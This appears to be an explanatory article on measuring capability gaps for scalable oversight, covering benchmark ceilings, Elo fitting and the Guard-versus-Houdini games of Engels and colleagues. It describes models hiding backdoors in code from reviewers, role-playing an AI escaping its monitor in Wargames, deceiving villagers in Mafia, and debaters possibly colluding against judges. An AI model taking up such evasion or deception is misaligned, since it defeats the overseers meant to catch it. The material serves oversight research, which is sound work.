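A benchmark can measure a gap only if its items are difficult enough for the stronger model. In item response theory (IRT), the information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of solving it. This is largest at P = 50%, and an equally discriminating item that a model solves 98.5% of the time gives only about a seventeenth as much.

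The ARC-AGI tests, a series of reasoning puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, have this problem. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists ten entries with exactly 98.5% on the first version, including these two:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |

The first test shows no gap and the third shows an enormous one, but a perfect score, like an unbroken run of wins, can't show how large the gap is. Models soon get near-perfect scores on harder tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on a cybersecurity test. Index builders therefore have to keep replacing tests, and Artificial Analysis dropped three popular ones from version 4.0 of its index.

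### Dependence on the test set-up

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also depended on the harness, the set-up ARC Prize used to run the test. In ARC-AGI-3, a model explores an unfamiliar game without being given the rules or the goal, so it has to remember what it has learned. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness.

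The previous version had a similar split. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which cost $26,000 to run, and 99.9% with the adapter, which cost $19,000.

The set-up can change which model is ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness, almost nine points above Astra. In ARC Prize's main results table, Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, about two points behind Astra.

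OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about which kind of score is fairer. In July 2026, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping the reasoning and condensing earlier context. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to make comparisons fair.

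Both positions are reasonable, but oversight depends on the gap in the set-up where the judge and player will work. If a training loop lets the player reason at length and run code but makes the judge answer immediately, the gap may be much wider there than on a leaderboard that tests both at full strength.

### When the order reverses

Even with good data and a sensible set-up, a general rating averages over many tasks, and the judge may work on only one. Here are two pairs of current models, each compared in ordinary chat and in a more specialised task. The lead is the first model's rating minus the second's.

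| Pair | Task | Ratings | Lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Chat | 1,504 and 1,466 | +38 | 55% |
| Fable 5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Web development | 1,654 and 1,471 | +183 | 74% |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Chat | 1,502 and 1,507 | −5 | 49% |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Building 3D scenes | 1,271 and 1,202 | +69 | 60% |

For the first pair, the chat rating gets the direction of the gap right but greatly understates its size. The gap was almost five times as wide in Arena's separate web development ranking, published in June.

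For the second pair, the gap changes sign between chat and 3D scenes. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a 55-task test on which Fable 5.2's 95% interval was 1,246 to 1,297. Even the bottom of that interval is 44 points above Opus 5.5's rating. The chat result is too close to a tie to show that Opus 5.5 is the better chat model. But a developer who used the chat ratings to choose a judge for Fable 5.2's 3D scenes would think Opus 5.5 was at least as capable as Fable 5.2, when it is clearly weaker at that task.

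This may be because most of chat voters' prompts don't need the extra ability. Mowshowitz's impression is that Fable 5.2 will be no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for work that is difficult, complex or long.

The order of two models can also change within chat. Claude Opus 4.7 is six points behind Opus 5.5 in the overall Text Arena ranking, but six points ahead when Arena counts only prompts about software and IT. Differences this small could be noise, but the larger ones are a reason to measure the gap on the task in question. Even then, a rating for building 3D scenes doesn't measure how well a model judges them.

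## How is skill at judging rated separately from general ability?

To rate judging on its own, researchers need a game that a model wins by judging well. Engels and colleagues use games in which one player, the Guard, wins by overseeing correctly, and its opponent, the Houdini, wins by defeating that oversight. They call a model's rating in one role of one game its domain Elo, and keep it separate from the model's general Elo on Chatbot Arena.

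A model's rating in one game can differ greatly from its rating across several. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess tournament between language models on Kaggle, a data-science platform. Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished 364 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which means it should win 89% of their chess games. When *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combined results from ten different games on the same platform, the two models were less than one point apart.

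A model's skill can also differ between roles in the same game. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) rated ten models separately on each side of several hidden-role games, including Resistance, in which a loyal majority tries to keep secret spies off its missions. GPT-5-mini was the best loyal player, with a rating of 1,296, but only average as a spy, at 1,076. Qwen2.5-3B was also about average as a spy, at 1,050, but was the worst loyal player, at 603. Detecting deception and practising it are evidently different skills, and a single rating for Resistance would average them together.

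Other researchers separate roles for similar reasons. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate a separate skill for each role in the party game Werewolf, because a model's win rate depends partly on which roles it was assigned. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for each other, notes that a model good at solving hard puzzles is not necessarily good at setting them.

### From games to ratings

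Engels and colleagues tested 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of ChatGPT-4o available in early 2025. Their method has five steps:

1. Every model plays as Guard against every model as Houdini. With 14 models, this makes up to 196 pairings.
2. Each pairing plays many times, with a new question or code sample each time if the game uses them. In one game, Wargames, each pairing played 50 times.
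3. The share of games that Guard i wins against Houdini j goes into row i and column j of a matrix, P.
4. Each model gets two unknown ratings, E_G as Guard and E_H as Houdini. The usual Elo formula turns the difference between a Guard's E_G and a Houdini's E_H into a predicted win rate for the Guard, p.
5. A program adjusts all the ratings together until the predictions are as close as possible to the matrix.

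"Close" here means having the lowest cross-entropy. For a single pairing with observed win rate P and predicted win rate p, this is

−[P ln p + (1 − P) ln(1 − p)]

The program adds up the penalties for its predictions over all pairings. If a Guard actually wins 60% of its games, the penalty is 0.67 for predicting 60%, 0.69 for predicting 50%, and 0.98 for predicting 90%, so a confident error adds much more to the total than a small one. The ratings that minimise the total are the ones that make the recorded results most probable. Arena fits its votes the same way.

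Engels and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They refit the ratings 200 times, each time on a new set of games drawn at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval for each rating. Fifty games in one fairly even pairing would determine the difference between two ratings only to within about 100 points either way. A Guard's rating draws on all its pairings, so with 13 opponents its margin of error shrinks to roughly 27 points.

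A Guard that wins every game has no finite rating. To keep every rating finite, He and colleagues add a penalty for ratings far from the average, but the penalty also makes gaps look too small when there are few games.

The main drawback of the method is that the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models. A fifteenth model would add 29 pairings. On Kaggle, Plomecka and colleagues play fewer games between two models once it is clear which is stronger. Models within 40 points of each other played 96% of their maximum number of games, and models at least 500 points apart played 16%. Overall, this saved 62% of the games.

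In a replay of an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played in full, the approach produced almost the same ranking with 76% fewer games. Playing fewer games between lopsided pairs has little effect on a ranking, but it is a drawback for oversight, because those games show how often a strong Guard still fails.

### What the ratings can be compared with

Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so researchers can shift a whole set of ratings by any constant, and their choices vary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model to 0, He and colleagues set the average to 1,000, and *The Token Games* gives 1,000 to whichever model comes first in the alphabet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's chess rating of 1,325 is therefore its lead over the weakest model in its tournament, and can't be used to predict how it would do against a human rated 1,325.

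A Guard rating of 1,200 in one oversight game and 1,000 in another doesn't mean that the model oversees better in the first game. Even within a single task, two models' ratings are directly comparable only if the models had the same tasks, tools, prompt and budget, and the ratings were fitted with the same starting assumptions. *DataTrace* (2026) gives this warning about its ratings for fault-finding models.

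Researchers can compare two quantities across games because neither depends on the constant. The first is the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's in the same game. The two roles play each other, so one constant covers both, and the same lead for the Guard always means the same predicted win rate. The second is the number of domain points a model gains for each extra point of general Elo.

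A higher Guard rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at overseeing than at defeating oversight, because the rules may favour Guards. He et al. measure this kind of bias by having every player move at random. If one side still wins more often, the advantage comes from the game rather than from skill.

### A worked example

Suppose that Guard A beats Houdini X in 60% of games and Houdini Y in 40%. Guard B beats X in 80% of games but hasn't played Y. The Elo formula converts each win rate into a difference between two ratings:

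| Pairing | Guard's win rate | Guard's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A against X | 60% | +70 |
| A against Y | 40% | −70 |
| B against X | 80% | +241 |

A's results put Y about 141 points above X. The results against X put B about 170 points above A and 241 above X. B should therefore lead Y by 241 − 141 = 100 points and win 64% of their games.

The calculation is simpler with odds. A's odds of winning are 3 to 2 against X and 2 to 3 against Y, so facing Y instead of X divides a Guard's odds by 2.25. B's odds are 4 to 1 against X, so they should be about 1.78 to 1 against Y, which is again a 64% chance of winning.

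This prediction assumes that the logarithm of the Guard's odds equals its rating minus the Houdini's rating, apart from the choice of units. Under this additivity assumption, every Guard loses the same number of points when X is swapped for Y, and no Guard can be unusually good or bad against a particular Houdini. Item response theory makes the same assumption when it subtracts an item's difficulty from a model's ability, provided that all items discriminate equally well.

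Now suppose that B does play Y and wins only 30% of the time. No set of ratings can reproduce all four results, and the best fit is a compromise:

| Pairing | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against X | 60% | 68% |
| A against Y | 40% | 32% |
| B against X | 80% | 72% |
| B against Y | 30% | 38% |

Every prediction from the fit is off by almost eight percentage points. The fit puts Guard B 40 points above Guard A, but B does 170 points better than A against Houdini X and 77 points worse against Houdini Y. If the tournament had included several more Houdinis like X, B's lead would have grown, even though neither Guard had changed.

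A single surprising result may still be due to chance. With 50 games in each pairing, B's win rate against Y would differ significantly from the predicted 64% only if it were below about 35% or above about 86%. A full matrix gives a much better test because fourteen models have 28 ratings, one of which is arbitrary, so 27 numbers have to account for as many as 196 win rates.

The bootstrap can't replace this test, because it measures how much the ratings would change with a different sample of games. With enough games, its intervals become narrow even if the ratings predict badly. Comparing the fitted win rates with the observed ones is a better check. Engels and colleagues make this possible by publishing a plot of the win rates for all their pairings.

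### When one number per role is not enough

The best-known failure of additivity is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any game. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues re-examined a cycle that earlier researchers had found among three Go programs: two versions of AlphaGo, here called V and P, and an older program, Zen. The table gives the first program's win rate.

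| Pairing | Observed | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| V against P | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| P against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against V | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version of Elo gives each program two more numbers, which describe how its style interacts with other programs' styles, and it picks the right favourite in all three. However, Balduzzi and colleagues fitted it to eight programs, so it used 24 numbers to fit at most 28 pairings, and we would expect a formula that flexible to fit well.

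Guards never play other Guards, so they can't form a cycle of three like this. But their ranking can reverse between opponents, as in the worked example, where A is the better Guard against Y and B is the better Guard against X. Balduzzi and colleagues also analyse results with this structure, treating each task as a player whose rating is its difficulty. They subtract the average skills and difficulties from the scores and look for patterns in what remains. In a Guard–Houdini matrix, a pattern might be a group of Guards that all do badly against the same few Houdinis.

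The ranking of two current models can reverse from one game to another. At one point, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within four points of each other in the combined ratings of Plomecka and colleagues. But Sol won their poker match by 118 to 82, while Opus 5 won their match in every board game except chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore list as a limitation that their leaderboard assumes each model has a single strength across games.

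Elo can also fail when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a game in which player 1 beats players 2 and 3 slightly more often than not, and player 2 nearly always beats player 3. If player 1 wins 60% of its games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3, the true order is 1, 2, 3. But if each pair plays 100 games, player 1 wins 120 in total and player 2 wins 135, so Elo rates player 2 highest.

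Balduzzi and colleagues proved that fitted Elo ratings always reproduce each player's total score. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating, by about 39 points, and Elo predicts that it will win 56% of its games against player 1, but it wins only 40%. Among Guards and Houdinis, the corresponding mistake would be to predict that a Guard will probably stop a Houdini that usually beats it.

Bertrand and colleagues correct this by giving each player a strength, u, and a consistency, v. The log-odds that player i beats player j become

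v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

A highly consistent player nearly always beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player's results stay closer to 50%. If every v is 1, the formula is ordinary Elo.

The researchers tested this rating by hiding 20% of the pairings in a range of games and trying to predict their results. It generally did better than Elo, with the greatest improvement in games with strong cycles. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, using more numbers per player didn't help. Human chess results fitted a single order of strength when the researchers used only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. Results from the strategy game StarCraft II fitted one less well, even with more than 200 games per pair.

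Debate's format creates a further problem, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, no matter how persuasive the debaters are. The Elo formula instead predicts a win rate that keeps falling towards zero as the judge's rating drops further below the debaters'. When many judges are close to guessing, the fit has to keep their ratings near the debaters', so the resulting gap partly reflects the number of answers to choose from.

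Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the one-number model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena votes. In most of the tests, they estimated the players' ratings from one part of the data and added these ratings as extra information when fitting the model to the rest. This wouldn't improve the fit if one number per player were enough. They rejected the model for all eight datasets, with p = 0.001 for Arena.

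Yet Elo often predicted the next result better than more complicated systems did. This table gives the average cross-entropy of the predictions, where lower is better:

| Data | Elo | Extended Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the number of games each player has. When data are sparse, a complicated system can't estimate all its parameters accurately, and Elo's simplicity more than makes up for its wrong assumption. Most pairs of tennis players in the data never met. Hearthstone had only 27 competitors and an average of about 178 games for each possible pair, and the more complicated systems did better there, though by less than 1%.

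A Guard–Houdini matrix is closer to the Hearthstone case, because every pairing plays dozens of games. Researchers who have filled one should have enough data to fit a richer model and test whether it predicts held-out games better. Elo would probably remain adequate for ranking Guards, but it is riskier for estimating how often a particular Guard would fail against a particular Houdini, which a safety case needs.

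### From general Elo to domain Elo

Only models that have played the game have a domain rating. To predict how other models would do, Engels and colleagues fit a curve from general Elo to domain Elo, with one curve for Guards and another for Houdinis. They expect three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all and small improvements make no difference, just as the average toddler wins no games of chess. Above that level, domain skill rises with general ability. Eventually, further gains in general ability may stop improving results, as when two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw.

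They call the curve the Double ReLU, after ReLU, a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a model with general Elo g, it is

E(g) = E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

The domain rating stays at its lower plateau, E₁, until general Elo reaches g₁, because both terms are zero. Between g₁ and g₂, it rises by α points for each point of general Elo. Above g₂, the second term cancels any further rise, so the rating stays at an upper plateau.

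Here is a made-up example with a lower plateau of 900, a slope α of 2, and a rise that begins at 1,150 and ends at 1,300:

| General Elo | Domain Elo |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | 900 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 1,400 | 1,200 |

Each row adds 100 points of general Elo, but the domain rating rises by 100, then 200, then nothing. The same gap in general Elo can therefore mean a large gap in domain rating between two middling models and none between two strong ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the middle section may not be straight and that they chose a line for simplicity. In their four oversight games, the slopes differed widely between games and between roles.

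Real data may not include both plateaus. A chess study of university students, for instance, would probably find nobody too weak to play and nobody close to perfect. Engels and colleagues therefore compare four curves:

- a straight line, which needs two numbers
- a line with a lower plateau, which needs three
- a line with an upper plateau, which also needs three
- the full Double ReLU, which needs four.

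The preferred curve is the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2(k − ln L), where k is the number of fitted numbers and L is the probability of the data under the best version of that curve. A curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it includes, so the criterion adds a penalty of 2 for each fitted number. Adding a plateau lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

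With 14 models, each curve has at most 14 points, which is very few for choosing between shapes. The criterion is known to favour complicated curves in small samples. It also only picks the best of the four candidates, all of which could be poor.

Even if the best fit is a straight line, the relationship may level off outside the range of the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. Any prediction for a 400-point gap, including the main results of Engels and colleagues, therefore extends the fitted lines beyond the models they tested.

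### Counting to 21

Before using the curve on oversight, Engels and colleagues tried it on the counting game described earlier, which has a known solution. On each turn, a player adds between 1 and 4 to the total. The player who starts can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. To do this, they choose each reply so that it and the opponent's last move add up to 5, such as replying to a 3 with a 2.

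The models' programs read the moves so far and printed the next one. A program lost if it crashed or made an invalid move, and it was supposed to finish within five seconds. The game therefore tested both whether a model could find the strategy and whether it could write working code.

The ratings followed the expected curve, with a lower plateau among the weakest models, then a rise, then an upper plateau once models had found the perfect strategy. The upper plateau was almost inevitable, because when two programs both play perfectly, whoever starts will win, and extra intelligence cannot improve on that. A ceiling in a solved game is therefore weak evidence that a game like Debate has one.

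Arena's voters may explain why some low-rated models were off the curve, but the game itself could also be the cause. The game depends on a single insight, so a model that knows the trick from its training data could do far better than its general ability suggests, and a more capable model could do far worse because of a bug in its program.

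## How does oversight success change as the gap widens?

Counting to 21 involves no oversight, so it could only test the shape of the curve. Engels and colleagues then applied the same method to four oversight games. For each game, the Guard and Houdini lines together predict how often a Guard with a given ability will succeed against a Houdini with a different ability.

### The four games

Mafia is a party game in which one of six players is secretly the Mafia and the other five are villagers. Here, the Houdini plays the Mafia and the Guard model plays all five villagers. Each night the Mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia, and the Mafia wins once only one villager remains.

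In Debate, the Guard is the judge and the Houdini plays both debaters, so the same model argues for the right answer and the wrong one. The set-up follows the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and the main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini tries to hide a flaw in a working program, and the Guard reviews the result. Automatic checks test whether the program still passes its original tests and whether the flaw works. If either check fails, the Houdini loses regardless of the Guard's verdict.

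Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One player, the Houdini, plays an AI trying to escape, and the other, the Guard, plays the system that monitors it. Over five rounds, both send plans to a third model, the Narrator, which describes what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Gemini 2.0 Flash is always the Narrator. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to take part, so the remaining 13 models played 50 games per pairing, for a total of 8,450 games.

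This table shows how ratings in each role changed with general Elo:

| Game | Guard ratings | Houdini ratings | What settles the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rise steeply | Rise less steeply | The players' votes |
| Debate | Rise | Flat | The judge's choice |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rise steeply | Automatic checks and the Guard's verdict |
| Wargames | Rise | Mostly flat | The Narrator |

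"Flat" is approximate. Engels and colleagues call the Houdini ratings in Wargames mostly constant in the paper, but in a blog post they write that the ratings rise, more slowly and less cleanly than the Guard ratings. In one version of the paper, they also mention that some fitted slopes were slightly negative. They treated these slopes as flat with noise and set them to zero before making predictions.

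The slopes also depend on the questions. Debates about the stories in QuALITY and the logic puzzles in PrOntoQA produced lines similar to those for TruthfulQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the lines were mostly flat for both judges and debaters, so more capable judges did little better than weak ones.

### Success after one step

Suppose that both lines are straight. A Guard with general Elo g has a domain rating of b_G + m_G·g, where b_G is the intercept of the Guard line and m_G is its slope. A Houdini that is Δ points more capable has a rating of b_H + m_H·(g + Δ). The Guard's lead is therefore

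L = (b_G − b_H) + (m_G − m_H)·g − m_H·Δ

and the usual Elo formula turns the lead into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1/(1 + 10^(−L/400))

The gap, Δ, appears only in the last term, where the Houdini's slope, m_H, multiplies it. If m_H is 1, a given Guard's odds of success fall tenfold for every 400 points the gap widens. If m_H is 0.25, the same fall takes 1,600 points. If m_H is zero, the gap doesn't affect the odds.

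The Guard's own level, g, also matters unless the slopes are equal. When both models improve by the same amount, the gap stays the same, but the Guard's lead changes by m_G − m_H for each point of improvement. Equal improvement should therefore help the Guard in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and hurt it in Backdoor Code.

In each of three made-up games, a Guard with a general Elo of 1,200 leads an equally capable Houdini by 100 points, so it wins 64% of the time.

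| Guard's general Elo | Houdini's general Elo | Gap | Flat Houdini line (m_G = 1, m_H = 0) | Steeper Guard line (m_G = 2, m_H = 1) | Steeper Houdini line (m_G = 0.2, m_H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 1,200 | 1,300 | 100 | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 200 | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| 1,300 | 1,400 | 100 | 76% | 64% | 39% |
| 1,100 | 1,300 | 200 | 50% | 24% | 47% |

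In this table, the success rate at a 100-point gap ranges from 39% to 76%, depending on the game and the Guard's capability. With the flat Houdini line, a stronger Guard can do better than a weaker one at the same 200-point gap.

The last row also shows that the effect of the gap depends on which side creates it. If a developer keeps the judge and improves the player, the Guard's lead falls by m_H points for each point of gap. If the developer keeps the player and picks a weaker judge, the lead falls by m_G points for each point of gap, because the Houdini's rating doesn't change. In Debate, m_H is close to zero but m_G is not, so upgrading the debaters should reduce the Guard's lead only a little, while downgrading the judge should reduce it a lot.

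Carro and colleagues varied only the judges, so their results are evidence about the Guard's slope but not the Houdini's. An experiment that kept one judge and varied the debaters might find that the gap hardly matters, and this would not contradict their results. A study that reports only the gap leaves out the information needed to reconcile the two findings.

The intercepts are the ratings that the lines would give a model with a general Elo of zero, more than 1,100 points below the weakest model in the study. Unless the slopes are equal, which intercept is higher depends on Arena's arbitrary choice of zero, so it makes more sense to compare the lines within the range of the data. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini ratings were systematically lower than the Guard ratings across that range, but the Houdini line was steeper. Engels and colleagues therefore warn that a future model could be better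 as a Houdini than as a Guard. In the made-up game with the steeper Houdini line, the Houdini rating overtakes the Guard rating at a general Elo of 1,325.

Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight games with a higher intercept for Guards, a steep Guard line and a shallow Houdini line. All three recommendations follow from the formula, as long as the intercepts are measured at a sensible point on the capability scale. But a safety guarantee would require a very large lead. A Guard needs a lead of about 800 points to succeed 99% of the time and 2,000 to fail only once in 100,000 games. Fifty games per pairing can't test these predictions, since even 50 straight wins would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

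### Why more capable Houdinis did not always do better

The flat line in Debate is the most encouraging result. Engels and colleagues suggest that a judge specialised in oversight could remain effective against extremely persuasive models. They also say the flat line is expected because debate is adversarial. One model plays both debaters, so any improvement strengthens the case for both the right answer and the wrong one, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

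If that is the explanation, the result depends on having an opponent of equal strength and wouldn't show that a judge can resist a persuasive model arguing alone, as in consultancy. The balance could also fail within a debate if advanced debaters collude to deceive the judge, or if some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these problems but treat them as out of scope, and refer to other debate protocols that address some of them.

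The rising Guard line in Debate is also a little ambiguous, because more capable judges are more likely to know the answer before the debate starts. Most of the proprietary judges that Carro and colleagues tested already knew it. Some of the slope may therefore reflect what the judges knew rather than how well they weighed the arguments.

The steep Houdini line in Backdoor Code mostly measures whether a model can complete a difficult programming task, and is weak evidence of how well it can deceive a reviewer. More capable Houdinis produced more flaws that passed the automatic checks, but the flaws that passed were no more likely to escape detection when a more capable model had written them. Engels and colleagues checked this with one Guard, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

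The share of a Houdini's attempts that produce working flaws cannot exceed 100%, which matters for extrapolation. If a Guard misses 40% of working flaws, a Houdini whose attempts work half the time will win 20% of its games, and one whose attempts always work will win 40%. After that, the Houdini can only improve by making its flaws harder to detect, and more capable models in this study did not do so. A straight line would keep predicting more wins for the Houdini beyond that point.

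However, the working flaws aren't quite comparable across models, because weaker models may have succeeded mainly on easier programs, where a flaw might be easier or harder to spot. Engels and colleagues also note that their flaws are simpler than real ones and often obvious to humans. Models that learned to write subtler flaws might have a rising detection-avoidance curve, which this experiment could not reveal.

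### A third model decides Wargames

Debate is the only one of the four games in which the Guard's verdict alone decides the outcome. In Mafia, the Houdini also votes. In Backdoor Code, the Guard reviews the program, but automatic checks can settle the game without that review. In Wargames, the Guard makes plans and the Narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges them. A Wargames rating therefore measures how well a model's plans fare with that Narrator.

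Gemini 2.0 Flash was a reasonable Narrator for this set of players because its general Elo of 1,356 was the second highest of the 14 models, after a version of ChatGPT-4o at 1,377. But repeating the game with today's models and the same Narrator would mean using a weak judge to measure how well other models oversee strong players. Replacing the Narrator would solve that problem but make the new ratings hard to compare with the old ones.

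The Narrator may also explain the flat Houdini line. If it can't distinguish an excellent plan from a good one, more capable Houdinis will gain nothing from their extra ability. The Narrator also added its own material to the stories, including the same invented scientist in 12% of the transcripts. But Guard ratings rose with general ability under the same Narrator, so it must have responded to some differences in quality.

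Engels and colleagues suggest instead that the Houdini line is flat because all the models used roughly similar strategies. They tried to make it rise by limiting each side to five actions per round and telling the Narrator to be strict. Neither change made a significant difference, which makes the flat line somewhat more convincing. The published version of the game includes both changes. They caution, however, that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and that a model with creative plans might not be able to execute them.

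### What chance alone achieves

Success rates from different games are hard to compare because guessing works better in some than in others. For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues predict a success rate of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by flipping a coin. All four rates are for the best chain of overseers, so a single step can't do better.

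Oversight success rates can also be low in a game with a nearly flat Houdini line, as in Wargames. A flat line means that improving the Houdini makes little difference. The Guard can still lose most games, because a Guard far below its opponent in general Elo may just be a weak Guard.

Engels and colleagues point out the 50% baseline in Debate themselves, and add that random players almost never win the other games. For Mafia, this seems to be wrong. Suppose that each day's vote eliminated one of the surviving players at random. If the game starts with a night, five players remain on the first day and three on the second. The villagers then have a one in five chance of removing the Mafia on the first day and, if they miss, a one in three chance on the second:

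1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15, or about 47%

If the game starts with a day instead, the villagers win 37.5% of the time. Both figures are far above the predicted 13.5%. A real team of villagers could do worse than chance, because the Mafia can talk them into suspecting each other. But villagers who expected to win only 13.5% of their games would win more often by ignoring the discussion and drawing lots. The Elo formula doesn't account for the minimum win rate that drawing lots provides, just as it doesn't account for the one that guessing provides in Debate.

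### How far the lines reach

Predictions for a 400-point gap extend the lines beyond the models' 274-point range, and wide gaps are rare even within that range. Of the 196 possible pairings, only eight match a Guard with a Houdini at least 200 points more capable, and only two have a gap of more than 250. In more than half of the pairings, the Guard is at least as capable as the Houdini. The lines still give predictions for wide gaps, but few games directly test them.

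A Houdini line could look flat even if the true slope were large enough to matter. As a rough calculation, if the models' Houdini ratings typically lie about 50 points above or below the fitted line, the 95% interval for the slope with these 14 general ratings would be about ±0.37. At a 400-point gap, this is an uncertainty of about 150 rating points in either direction, which turns a predicted success rate of 50% into a range from 30% to 70%.

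Noise in the general ratings is another problem, because errors in the variable on the horizontal axis usually make a fitted slope too shallow. For Houdinis, this would make a widening gap look less dangerous than it is. But noise can't fully explain the flat Houdini line in Debate, because the Guard line used the same general ratings and still rose.

Applying the fitted lines to current models would mean extrapolating further. Gemini 4 Carbon's Arena rating of 1,527 is 150 points above the strongest model in the study, if Arena's scale has not shifted since. The formula depends on the Guard's own level as well as the gap, so even a pair of current models only 50 points apart could lie outside the range of the data. Engels and colleagues assume for their predictions that no rating levels off at higher abilities, although under their own theory ratings eventually should.

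The formula also has no term for task difficulty. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether oversight protocols still work as problems get harder, as well as when models get more capable. Difficulty could change both lines. With the same debaters and the same gap, a judge might easily follow a debate about a common misconception but not one about a research-level proof.

### Prompted and trained opponents

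The Houdinis in all four games were ordinary models instructed to play an adversarial role. Training them to win might have made them much better at it. Engels and colleagues say training was infeasible across the range of models they tested, because many were proprietary and outsiders could not fine-tune them. Prompting let them study deception in many models, but they concede that it may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

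Training the Houdinis, rather than only giving them instructions, could change the formula in two ways. If training helped every Houdini equally, it would raise the intercept, b_H, and lower the Guard's chances at every gap. If it helped capable models more, it would raise the slope, m_H, and the gap would matter more than the published lines suggest. The reassuring results are especially vulnerable because they depend on capable Houdinis having had little advantage over weak ones, and the capable ones may have had abilities that instructions alone didn't bring out.

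Training can also change a player's domain rating without changing its general ability, as in Zhou's experiment on school mathematics. A line fitted to general Elo would have predicted no change in that player's chances of persuading the judge. A player that trains against its judge would need its domain rating remeasured during training.

The other simplifications are easier to fix. Engels and colleagues tested Mafia only with five villagers and one Mafia player, and they expect that more Mafia players, extra roles or teams of mixed ability could change the slopes. They think the most important next step is to study more realistic games, including the methods laboratories use to train and control models. In one version of the paper, they leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice, because that depends on the slopes and intercepts for the methods developers plan to use.

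## Which measured gap predicts whether a critic will help a weaker judge?

A developer with a weak judge can add a critic, a model that reads the player's answer and comments on it before the judge decides. Bob has this role in the DeepMind training loop described earlier. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that critics helped some judges a lot and others not at all. General ratings would suggest that a critic can help any weaker judge, because it is usually about as capable as the player. The researchers looked for a measurement that would predict which judges benefit.

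### Five pairs of models

In each experiment, one model is both player and critic. As the player, it writes an answer. As the critic, it reads the answer, reasons about it, and agrees or disagrees. The two sides then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The judge sees the whole task, and the critic never has to argue for a side it thinks is wrong. The baseline is consultancy, in which the player explains its own answer without a critic.

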